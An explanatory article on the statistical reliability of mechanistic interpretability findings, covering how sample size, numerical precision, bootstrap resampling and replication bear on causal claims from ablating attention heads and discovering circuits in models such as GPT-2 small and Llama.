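# Statistical reliability of interpretability findings: what sample size, numerical precision and replication across datasets can establish about causal claims

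## What is a causal finding in a neural network, and how can it be unreliable?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Their main experimental tool is the intervention, in which they change some of the network's internal activity during a run and measure how the output changes. If switching off one part makes the network worse at finishing a sentence with the right name, they conclude that the part helps to pick the name, which is a causal claim. The evidence for it is an average over a limited set of sentences, computed in rounded arithmetic, so it can be misleading even when nobody has made a mistake. Researchers can guard against this by testing more inputs, computing with more digits, and repeating the measurement on other datasets.

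### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use language models of a type known as the transformer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the task on which developers train such a model: given a stretch of text, predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Inside the model each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that list step by step. Every layer adds its own contribution, so the list at any depth is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step for layer $l$ as

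$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of the layer's attention part and $f$ the output of its feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, selects which of them to draw on, and writes what it gathers into the current one. All these intermediate numbers are activations. After the last layer the model turns the residual stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities.

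GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, is the standard model for these experiments. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their main output measure was the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and a difference that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

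### Interventions, probes and circuits

To find out whether a particular head matters for this, researchers can ablate it, which means removing its contribution. The crudest way is to set the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suspected this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so averaging removed the information about which name occurred twice and kept the rest.

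Activation patching is a more targeted intervention, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one chosen activation with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompt that supplies the saved activation determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts of the model that track language, but might not locate the parts that recall the city.

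Wang and colleagues patched heads with activations from the three-name sentences and let each change reach the logits only directly. Three heads near the end of the network stood out because patching any of them sharply reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The running example is the finding that removing such a head lowers this logit difference.

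Some claims concern not a head but a direction in activation space, which is a particular pattern across many activations. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up. The researchers intervened by forcing the direction to ten times its normal maximum, and the model, asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. Training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations, doesn't intervene on the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. If a probe can predict from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, then that layer contains information about refusal. That doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer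 might encode some other concept that influences both.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task. When they mean-ablated everything outside it except the feed-forward layers, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference.

### The claim as an average

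"This head supports the right name" sounds like a fact about the head. To test it, a researcher has to turn it into a quantity. Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For an intervention the natural choice is an expected value:

$$\tau_D = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')\sim D}\big[\,Y_{x'}(x) - Y(x)\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary sentence and $x'$ is the sentence that supplies the replacement activation (zero ablation needs no $x'$). $Y(x)$ is the output measure on the untouched run, here the logit difference, and $Y_{x'}(x)$ is the same measure with the head's output replaced by its value on $x'$. $D$ is the distribution that produces the pairs. If the logit difference drops from 3.4 to 2.6 for one pair, the effect on that pair is −0.8, and $\tau_D$ is the average of such effects over all the pairs that $D$ could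 produce. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) express the importance of a component in the same way, and stress that the effect is a random variable whose value varies from pair to pair, often widely.

Changing the distribution, the intervention or the output measure in the formula changes the quantity it defines. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a pruned copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He swapped units' values between two images, in both networks, and checked whether the two networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The figures differ because the swapping probabilities differ, so a paper that reports "fidelity" without the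 swapping rule has left out part of its claim.

Nobody can run every sentence in $D$. What a study reports is

$$\hat\tau_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,\tilde Y_{x'_i}(x_i) - \tilde Y(x_i)\,\big],$$

an average over $n$ pairs. The tildes are there because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, typically 16 or 32, and rounds at nearly every step of a long calculation.

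### Four sources of error

Let $\theta$ be the effect that the claim is really about, $D^*$ the distribution of inputs it is meant to cover, and $\tau_n$ the same average as $\hat\tau_n$ but in exact arithmetic. Then the total error splits into four terms:

$$\hat\tau_n - \theta = (\hat\tau_n - \tau_n) + (\tau_n - \tau_D) + (\tau_D - \tau_{D^*}) + (\tau_{D^*} - \theta).$$

| Term | Source of error | Check that addresses it |
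|---|---|---|
| $\hat\tau_n - \tau_n$ | Rounding | Higher numerical precision |
| $\tau_n - \tau_D$ | Sampling: these $n$ inputs differ from $D$ as a whole | More inputs |
| $\tau_D - \tau_{D^*}$ | The tested distribution differs from the one the claim covers | Replication on other datasets |
| $\tau_{D^*} - \theta$ | Design: the procedure measures something other than the claimed effect | None of the three |

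Each check addresses only its own term and doesn't change the others. With a million sentences, the sampling term is close to zero, so the study has a very precise estimate of whatever its procedure measures on $D$, but that quantity may still be far from $\theta$.

The distribution term is easy to underrate because researchers usually generate their test sentences from a handful of templates. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not extend to behaviour outside the prompt distributions used. In the name task, Wang and colleagues moved outside the original distribution by inserting one sentence that mentions the right name a second time. For example, they added "Mary had a good day" after John and Mary go to the store and before John gives away a bottle of milk. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Inserting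 a sentence that repeated the wrong name did not have this effect, so the extra length was not the cause. A head's effect measured on the original templates may therefore not hold for prompts that repeat the right name.

An experiment's design can also make a finding unreliable. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that "ablated" a head only after the layer had mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it removed part of the mixture rather than any particular head. Using more sentences or higher numerical precision would only have measured the effect of removing that part more exactly. Asiaee describes the same limit in his own statistical method, which estimates a stated quantity but cannot settle whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

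### Standard error, confidence interval and bootstrap

If a researcher drew another hundred sentences from $D$ and measured the head's effect again, the average would come out slightly different. The standard error is the typical size of that fluctuation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for model evaluations, which also applies here: $\text{SE} = s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across inputs. For an intervention, $s$ should be the standard deviation of the per-sentence differences between the two runs. Some sentences have a high logit difference with or without the head, and subtracting one run from the other removes that variation. The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent draws. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, and the head may well have similar effects on sentences that share a template, in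 which case the formula understates the standard error. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the average, in the simplest case the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If many researchers each drew their own sample from $D$ and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain $\tau_D$. This guarantee covers only sampling error, not the other entries in the table above. It also relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve, and it can fail when there are few draws. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that below a few hundred data points the simple interval is usually too narrow, often dramatically. Their evidence comes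 from benchmark scores rather than interventions, but many intervention studies have samples that small.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. The researcher draws $n$ inputs at random with replacement from the original $n$, so that some occur more than once and others are left out, and recomputes the result. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the recomputed values as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average. It is useful for results such as circuits, which have no textbook standard error. Méloux and colleagues, for example, resampled their data 100 times and reran the entire circuit search each time. But the bootstrap can only reuse the inputs the researcher already has, so if they all come from one template, every resample will too.

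Huang reports such an interval in a single-author preprint. Using corrected code, Huang picked out five heads of GPT-2 small that seemed to matter for a copying task. In this task, the model is given four words, then the first three again, and should predict the fourth. On 100 fresh examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The bootstrap interval was 0.353 to 0.474. That width implies a standard error of about 0.03 and a standard deviation between examples of about 0.3, so the effect on a single example can easily be double the average or close to zero.

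### Four things that pass for a repeat

Researchers say a result "replicated" after different kinds of checks, and Huang's paper includes all of them. The weakest is repeating the same computation. Huang reran every configuration and got byte-identical result files, apart from the timestamp. This establishes that the code is deterministic and the files are genuine. A rerun can't detect sampling error, because it uses the same examples, or rounding error, because it repeats the same roundings.

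Drawing new data from the same distribution tests sampling error. The 100 new examples were not used to choose the heads, and the ranking of all 144 heads on these examples correlated at 0.974 with the ranking on the first 100. In a larger run, with 500 examples instead of 200, the chosen heads again had far more effect than randomly chosen ones.

Huang also changed the distribution by testing the five heads on small addition problems. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.27, two thirds of the effect on copying, which weakens the case for calling them copying heads. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on addition by 0.139 in the first run but by only 0.056 in the larger one, where random heads showed at least as large a difference more than a quarter of the time.

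Finally, Huang applied the same procedure to DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. A head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, so this cannot confirm anything about the original five heads, but it does test whether the procedure finds heads of the same kind elsewhere. The heads it selected in DistilGPT2 again beat the random ones, and this time their surplus on copying also exceeded that of the random heads.

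## How many examples does the estimate of one effect need?

The number depends on how much the effect varies from input to input, compared with its average size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the per-input effects, $\tau$ their average over the distribution, and $c = s/|\tau|$ the ratio of the two. With $n$ independent inputs, a 95% interval extends about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ to either side of the estimate. If the researcher wants that half-width to be at most a fraction $r$ of the effect, then

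$$\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt n} \le r\,|\tau| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \left(\frac{1.96\,c}{r}\right)^2 .$$

For an interval of plus or minus 10% ($r = 0.1$), this gives about 96 examples when $c = 0.5$, 384 when $c = 1$ and 1,537 when $c = 2$. Halving $r$ quadruples the number. In Huang's copying experiment, the standard deviation was about three quarters of the mean effect, so 100 examples gave an interval of roughly plus or minus 15%. Narrowing it to 10% would have required about 216 examples.

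As the effect approaches zero, $c$ grows without limit and a relative target stops making sense. A researcher who wants to claim that a head does not matter should set an absolute half-width instead. If $s$ is 1 logit, an interval of plus or minus 0.05 logits requires about 1,537 inputs, so showing that a head has almost no effect can take more inputs than showing that it has a large one.

### A study that is too small

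Suppose that removing an attention head lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between sentences, and that a researcher tests 50 sentences. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$. An estimate is conventionally called statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the measured drop must be at least 0.28. Any significant drop the researcher reports will therefore be at least 2.8 times the true one.

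This happens in about 10.5% of such studies. In another 0.4%, the estimate is significant in the wrong direction, so the head appears to work against the right answer. The study's power, the probability that it detects the effect, is therefore about 11%.

Medical researchers usually plan for a power of 80%. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. For the head in the example, that means about 785 sentences. This is enough to detect the effect but not to measure it well, because the interval still extends 0.07 to either side, or 70% of the effect. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 10% of the effect would take about 38,400 sentences.

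### The winner's curse

If researchers publish only their significant results, the published estimates of a small effect will be too large. The table shows the consequences for the same head, calculated with the formulas in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020). The true effect is 0.1 in every row.

| Sentences | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of significant estimates |
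|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 17% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 29% | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 52% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 785 | 80% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse. Gelman and Carlin measure it with the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. With 50 sentences, the ratio is about 3.4. They also use the Type S (sign) error rate, the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which is about 3.5% here. As a rule of thumb, they find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below 10%.

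Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is 50% or less, the 95% confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. With 50 sentences, they contain it about 74% of the time.

Even a large sample can be too small to estimate a small effect reliably. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had 56% girls among their first-born children, against 48% for the others. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But given earlier research on the sex ratio, even a true difference of 1 point would be implausibly large. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time, and its magnitude would average about eight times the true difference.

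The table also shows why reported effects tend to shrink as samples grow. The effect in the last column appears to fall from 0.34 to 0.11, even though the head itself hasn't changed. If researchers reported every result, significant or not, the average would be 0.1 in every row. Selective reporting should therefore produce a steady decline as studies get larger, and that decline is no reason to doubt the larger studies.

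Psychologists have seen similar declines. Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis*, cite a large replication project in which the average effect fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications, and another in which it roughly halved. They attribute these declines only partly to low power. A single drop is weak evidence of inflation, because the later estimate also varies by chance and the new inputs may come from a different distribution. Researchers can also inflate an estimate without a significance test, by measuring every attention head and reporting the largest effect.

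### Choosing the numbers to plan with

To use either calculation, a researcher has to guess $s$ and $\tau$ before the main experiment, and a pilot is the natural way to do that. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) recommends a pilot for claims about how a network computes. The researcher uses the pilot to predict how many tests the claim will need and can register that number before testing, as is customary in clinical trials. Gelman and Carlin, however, warn against taking the effect size from preliminary data.

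The two pieces of advice are compatible if the pilot is used mainly to estimate the spread. With 50 sentences, the estimate of $s$ is typically off by about 10% if the effects follow a bell curve. The estimate of the mean is typically off by 0.14, which is more than the effect in the example. A researcher who got a significant pilot result of 0.34 and took it as the true effect would plan about 68 sentences for 80% power, but the real power would be 13%. It is safer to take the effect size from independent evidence, or to use the smallest effect that would matter to the claim.

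After the experiment, a researcher can correct for the winner's curse by shrinking the estimate towards zero. Van Zwet and Cator multiply it by $\sigma_\tau^2/(\text{SE}^2 + \sigma_\tau^2)$, where $\sigma_\tau$ is the typical size of effects of this kind. They assume that these effects follow a bell curve around zero. The researcher has to guess $\sigma_\tau$, and a wrong guess makes the correction too strong or too weak. If $\sigma_\tau$ is 0.1, the factor for the 50-sentence study is one third, and an estimate of 0.34 becomes 0.11.

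Some methodologists do not find Type S and Type M rates useful for planning. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum, and report the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In the running example, the critical effect size is 0.28. A reader can compare it with a plausible effect of 0.1 and see, without further calculation, that the study was too small.

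### Paired comparisons

Researchers can often reduce $s$ instead of increasing $n$. Subtracting two runs on the same sentences removes the variation they share, and how much this saves depends on their correlation. When both measurements have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$ across sentences, the variance of the difference is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

for paired measurements and $2\sigma^2$ for measurements on two separate sets of sentences. At $\rho = 0.9$, pairing reduces the number of sentences tenfold. With no correlation it gains nothing.

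Most ablation studies already pair the intact and altered runs. Researchers more easily forget to pair when they compare two heads, circuits or models, and then they report two averages with separate error bars. Miller recommends reporting the differences question by question, with their own standard error. Asiaee did this for two compressed copies of his digit-recognising network, one with merged units and one with randomly deleted units, and gave both the same images and interventions. Their rates of disagreement with the original network differed by 3.3 percentage points. One method gave an interval of plus or minus 1.6 points, narrow enough to tell the copies apart, while a cruder method gave plus or minus 6.7 points, too wide to do so.

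### What counts as one example

Prompts that share a template or a question are worth fewer than the same number of independent ones, and a researcher can calculate how many fewer. Suppose a researcher writes 100 questions and 10 paraphrases of each, and that the effects on two paraphrases of the same question have a correlation $\gamma$. For $k$ questions with $m$ paraphrases each, the standard result is that the sample is worth

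$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\gamma}$$

independent prompts. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the thousand prompts are worth about 182. With an unlimited number of paraphrases they would be worth 200, so beyond this point only new questions help.

The bootstrap has to resample these groups whole. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples by question, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. Repeated answers to the same prompt also need to stay together, because counting them as independent makes the standard error too small, according to the Python library *evalci* (2026). How much this matters for interventions isn't well documented. For ordinary model evaluations, the same paper cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. A standard error half its proper size would be correct only with four times as many independent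 inputs.

The right unit to sample depends on the claim. "This head in GPT-2 small copies names" is about one network, so the sample should consist of prompts. "Networks trained on this task develop a copying head" is about what training produces, so the sample should consist of networks trained from different random starting points, and ten thousand prompts on one network give a sample size of one.

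Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* treats the trained model as the unit. Its pipeline, Predict-Intervene-Validate, has three stages. First, the researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism and registers it before generating the models to test it on. Second, the researcher intervenes, for instance by editing weights or clamping activations, with controls and at several strengths. Third, the researcher freezes all settings and tests whether the claim holds outside the original conditions.

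Bugaud applied this to Elman networks, which are simple recurrent networks that read a sequence one step at a time and feed their internal state back into themselves. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of that state that do not vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and 92.0% of the positive cases were identified. Editing the hypothesised mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases, and the claim also held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. Of Bugaud's initial 15 hypotheses, 13 failed thresholds registered in advance. More of them could have passed if the thresholds had been set afterwards.

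Bugaud also derives sample sizes for each stage from power analysis. If 8 of 10 trained networks contain a mechanism, for example, the 95% interval for the share of all such networks runs from about 44% to 97%. If 240 of 300 do, it runs from about 75% to 84%. Samples of this size are feasible for small recurrent networks, but nobody is going to train 300 frontier language models for an interpretability paper. Claims about what large models in general learn therefore rest on very small samples of models, however many prompts the researchers used. Bugaud's results also come from one author studying one mechanism, so they show that the pipeline can be carried out but provide little evidence about how often claims about transformers would pass it.

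### Adding data until the result is significant

Running another hundred prompts usually takes little time or compute, so a researcher with a borderline result may add some and check again. Each extra check raises the chance of a false finding, because an ordinary 95% interval has a 5% error rate only at a single sample size chosen in advance. If the true effect is zero and a researcher checks ten times at equal spacing, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 19%. With unlimited checks, it reaches 100%. The running average converges to zero, but its ratio to its standard error keeps fluctuating and eventually goes beyond ±1.96.

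One valid solution is to treat the first batch as a pilot, discard it, and test a new batch whose size is fixed beforehand. The other is to use a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of intervals, one for each sample size. For a 95% sequence, the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that the researcher can therefore check the estimate after each input and stop for any reason while still controlling the error rate.

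Asiaee gives a construction for scores between 0 and 1. For a single sample size, a bound due to the statistician Hoeffding gives an interval with half-width $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. To cover all sample sizes at once, one divides $\delta$ among them, giving the $n$-th interval the share

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these shares add up to exactly $\delta$. Each interval then uses its own $\delta_n$ in Hoeffding's formula. At $n = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the half-width rises from 0.030 to 0.070, which is the price of being allowed to look at any time.

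A second construction depends on betting and gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. After $n$ scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$ the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big),$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. So a researcher can discard every $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars, and the values that remain form the 95% interval. If the scores cluster tightly around 0.97, bets against 0.90 win nearly every round and that value goes quickly.

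### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee built these sequences into a method for intervention experiments called Certified Interventional Fidelity. A researcher using it specifies the input distribution, the intervention distribution and a score that ranges from 0 to 1, then collects results until the lower end of the interval passes a chosen threshold.

He tested it on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. For each circuit, he ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the activations of those heads from the clean prompt, and measured the fraction of the lost logit difference that this recovered. Average recovery was between 95.9% and 97.2% for every circuit.

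| Circuit | Average recovery | Examples to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Examples to certify 0.90, betting | Examples to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The last column again shows that a smaller margin requires more examples. The 13-head circuit is 0.022 above the 0.95 threshold and needs 357 examples, while the 7-head circuit is 0.009 above it and needs more than four times as many.

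Asiaee reports that certification with the Hoeffding sequence took 10 to 30 times as many tests as with betting. But a confidence sequence needs more tests than the ordinary intervals that most researchers would use. In the digit experiments, even a copy identical to the original network needed 64 tests before the betting method certified 90% agreement. If the number of tests were fixed beforehand, 29 agreements in a row would rule out agreement below 90% at the 5% level. Asiaee accepts ordinary intervals when the sample is large and its size is fixed in advance.

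He also tested whether the guarantee holds when researchers stop early. In 500 simulated evaluations, he checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The nominal 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the evaluations. The Hoeffding intervals contained it in all of them, which means they were wider than necessary.

The method also lets a researcher focus on interventions that seem likely to fail. Counting these cases equally would bias the estimate, so the method gives over-sampled interventions proportionally less weight. The weighting kept the estimates correct, but focusing on likely failures did not reduce the number of tests needed in the digit experiments. To certify a fidelity just above the threshold, plain random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests, while a sampler that learned from past failures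 needed 3,800. To show that fidelity was low, they needed medians of 88 and 118. Each comparison used only five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs.

### What more examples cannot change

Gelman and Carlin suggest thinking of the true effect as the value one would observe in an infinitely large sample, so the researcher has to decide which distribution the sample comes from. Adding inputs does not correct a biased procedure or a sample from the wrong distribution, and it makes the estimate more misleading by narrowing its interval.

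Suppose the procedure overstates an effect by 0.05 logits, and the effect's standard deviation across inputs is 1 logit. With 50 inputs, the 95% interval still contains the right value about 94% of the time, because the sampling error is larger than the bias. This falls to 83% with 400 inputs and about 0.1% with 10,000, because the interval narrows around the biased value. A confidence sequence has the same problem.

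Even the scale of the score can cause the bias. Asiaee's intervals need scores between 0 and 1, so he counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. If a patch restored 70% of the logit difference on half the sentences and 130% on the other half, the average recovery would be 100% before capping and 85% after.

A larger sample also cannot determine which interventions and which output measure to use. In the digit experiments, Asiaee scored the same comparison both by whether the two networks gave the same answer and by how far apart their output probabilities were. When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, fidelity was 0.674 on the first measure and 0.578 on the second, and the intervals did not overlap. Both estimates can be right because they measure different things, and further sampling would only make the gap between them more certain.

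## Do circuits and directions stay the same when the data are resampled?

The error in the estimated effect of one attention head shrinks predictably as researchers add examples. A circuit is a set of connections that an algorithm selects because their estimated effects are the largest, so a small error in one estimate can add a connection to the circuit or remove one. Researchers who draw new data from the same distribution often get a different circuit, even when they have estimated each effect fairly precisely. A direction changes more gradually because it is an average, and each example moves it only slightly.

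### From scores to a circuit

To search for a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge links two nodes if the later one reads the earlier one's output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each input to an attention head is counted separately, as is usual. Patching them one at a time would take tens of thousands of runs per prompt, so researchers usually approximate the effect of patching each edge.

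Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge in a network using two forward passes and one backward pass. An edge's score is the change in its activation between a clean prompt and a corrupted one, multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure responds to that activation. A single gradient can be misleading if the response is curved, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. As Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the researcher then averages each edge's score over all the prompts, keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, and removes any that are disconnected from the rest.

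Sampling errors matter most for edges near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place, with true effects of 0.50 and 0.48 logits, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. With 100 prompts, each estimate has a standard error of 0.025, only about 5% of the effect. But the true effects differ by only 0.02, so if the two errors are independent, the weaker edge gets the higher estimate in about 29% of samples. Reducing this to 5% would take about 850 prompts.

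Researchers usually measure the agreement between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, suppose an algorithm keeps 20 edges. Fifteen have such large effects that they are always selected, and the other five come from ten equally likely candidates. Circuits found on two samples will share 2.5 of those candidates on average. They therefore share 17.5 edges out of the 22.5 that appear in either, and the index is about 0.78.

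### The largest of 144 heads that do nothing

Selection also inflates the estimated effects. Suppose none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect on some task. The estimates would still scatter around zero, and if their errors were independent, the largest would on average be 2.6 standard errors above zero. With 50 sentences and a standard deviation of 1 logit, that is 0.37 logits. A head with a real effect of 0.1 logits could easily rank below a head with no effect.

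About seven of the 144 inert heads would pass an ordinary significance test by chance. A stricter threshold of about 3.6 standard errors keeps the chance of even one false finding near 5%. The problem grows with the number of candidates. Among 32,491 inert edges, the largest estimated effect would on average be about 4.1 standard errors above zero.

A simpler remedy is to choose the head on one set of examples and estimate its effect on held-out data. The head was chosen partly because of errors in the first set, and the errors in the held-out data are independent of those, so an inert head's expected estimate is zero again. With only one head left to test, the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors is also valid again. Huang used 100 fresh examples for the five copying heads for this purpose. The drawback is a smaller sample at each stage, and splitting a dataset in half raises the standard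 error of the final estimate by 41%. Held-out data also can't recover a head with a real effect that was missed in the first half.

A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Measuring faithfulness on the data used to find the circuit can make the score too high, for the same reason that the winning head's effect is too large. Méloux and colleagues note that this practice is common, and they follow it themselves.

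### Resampling the data for three models

Méloux and colleagues applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the name task, a subject-verb agreement task, and a greater-than task, in which the model must complete a sentence like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

They reran the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits. The last row is an additional calculation from their figures.

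| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
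| Average of all available rows | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Average of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges, and 0.790 means about 88%. The paper concludes that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample and recommends that researchers routinely report this overlap under bootstrap resampling.

They also measured how much the effect of a single edge varies between prompts. The standard deviation was around half the mean when they measured the effect exactly, by ablating the edge, and often larger than the mean when they used gradient approximations.

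Changing the search settings could alter the circuit even more than changing the data. For the greater-than task on Llama Instruct, the most typical circuit among seven configurations had 28 edges. Another configuration, which replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt instead of with averages and combined scores by their median instead of their sum, produced a circuit with 10 edges. The two circuits shared three of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet they reproduced the model about equally well, giving a different answer from the full model on 20% and 19% of the prompts.

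### How to read the low overlap

If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts are enough for an interval of about plus or minus 10%. If it is one and a half times the mean, as it may be for an approximate score, the same 100 prompts give an interval of plus or minus 29%. Some of the instability comes from the approximation, and some from edges whose effects are too close together to rank, so it doesn't show that the causal effects themselves are too variable to measure.

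The circuits are also small, so changing a few edges has a large effect on the index. The name circuit in Llama had seven edges under the standard settings. If two seven-edge circuits differ in one edge, their index is 0.75, and if they differ in two, it is 0.56. In GPT-2 small, the agreement circuit had a single edge, which every search found, so the perfect score in that row is little evidence of how larger circuits would score.

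The three columns don't cover the same cases, because the agreement task was not paraphrased. On the five cases they share, the bootstrap average falls from 0.561 to 0.43. The difference between paraphrases and new datasets remains small and changes sign from case to case.

The difference between the bootstrap and new datasets is harder to explain. Plain averages from two bootstrap datasets differ by about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size, even though each bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, so the two columns should be similar.

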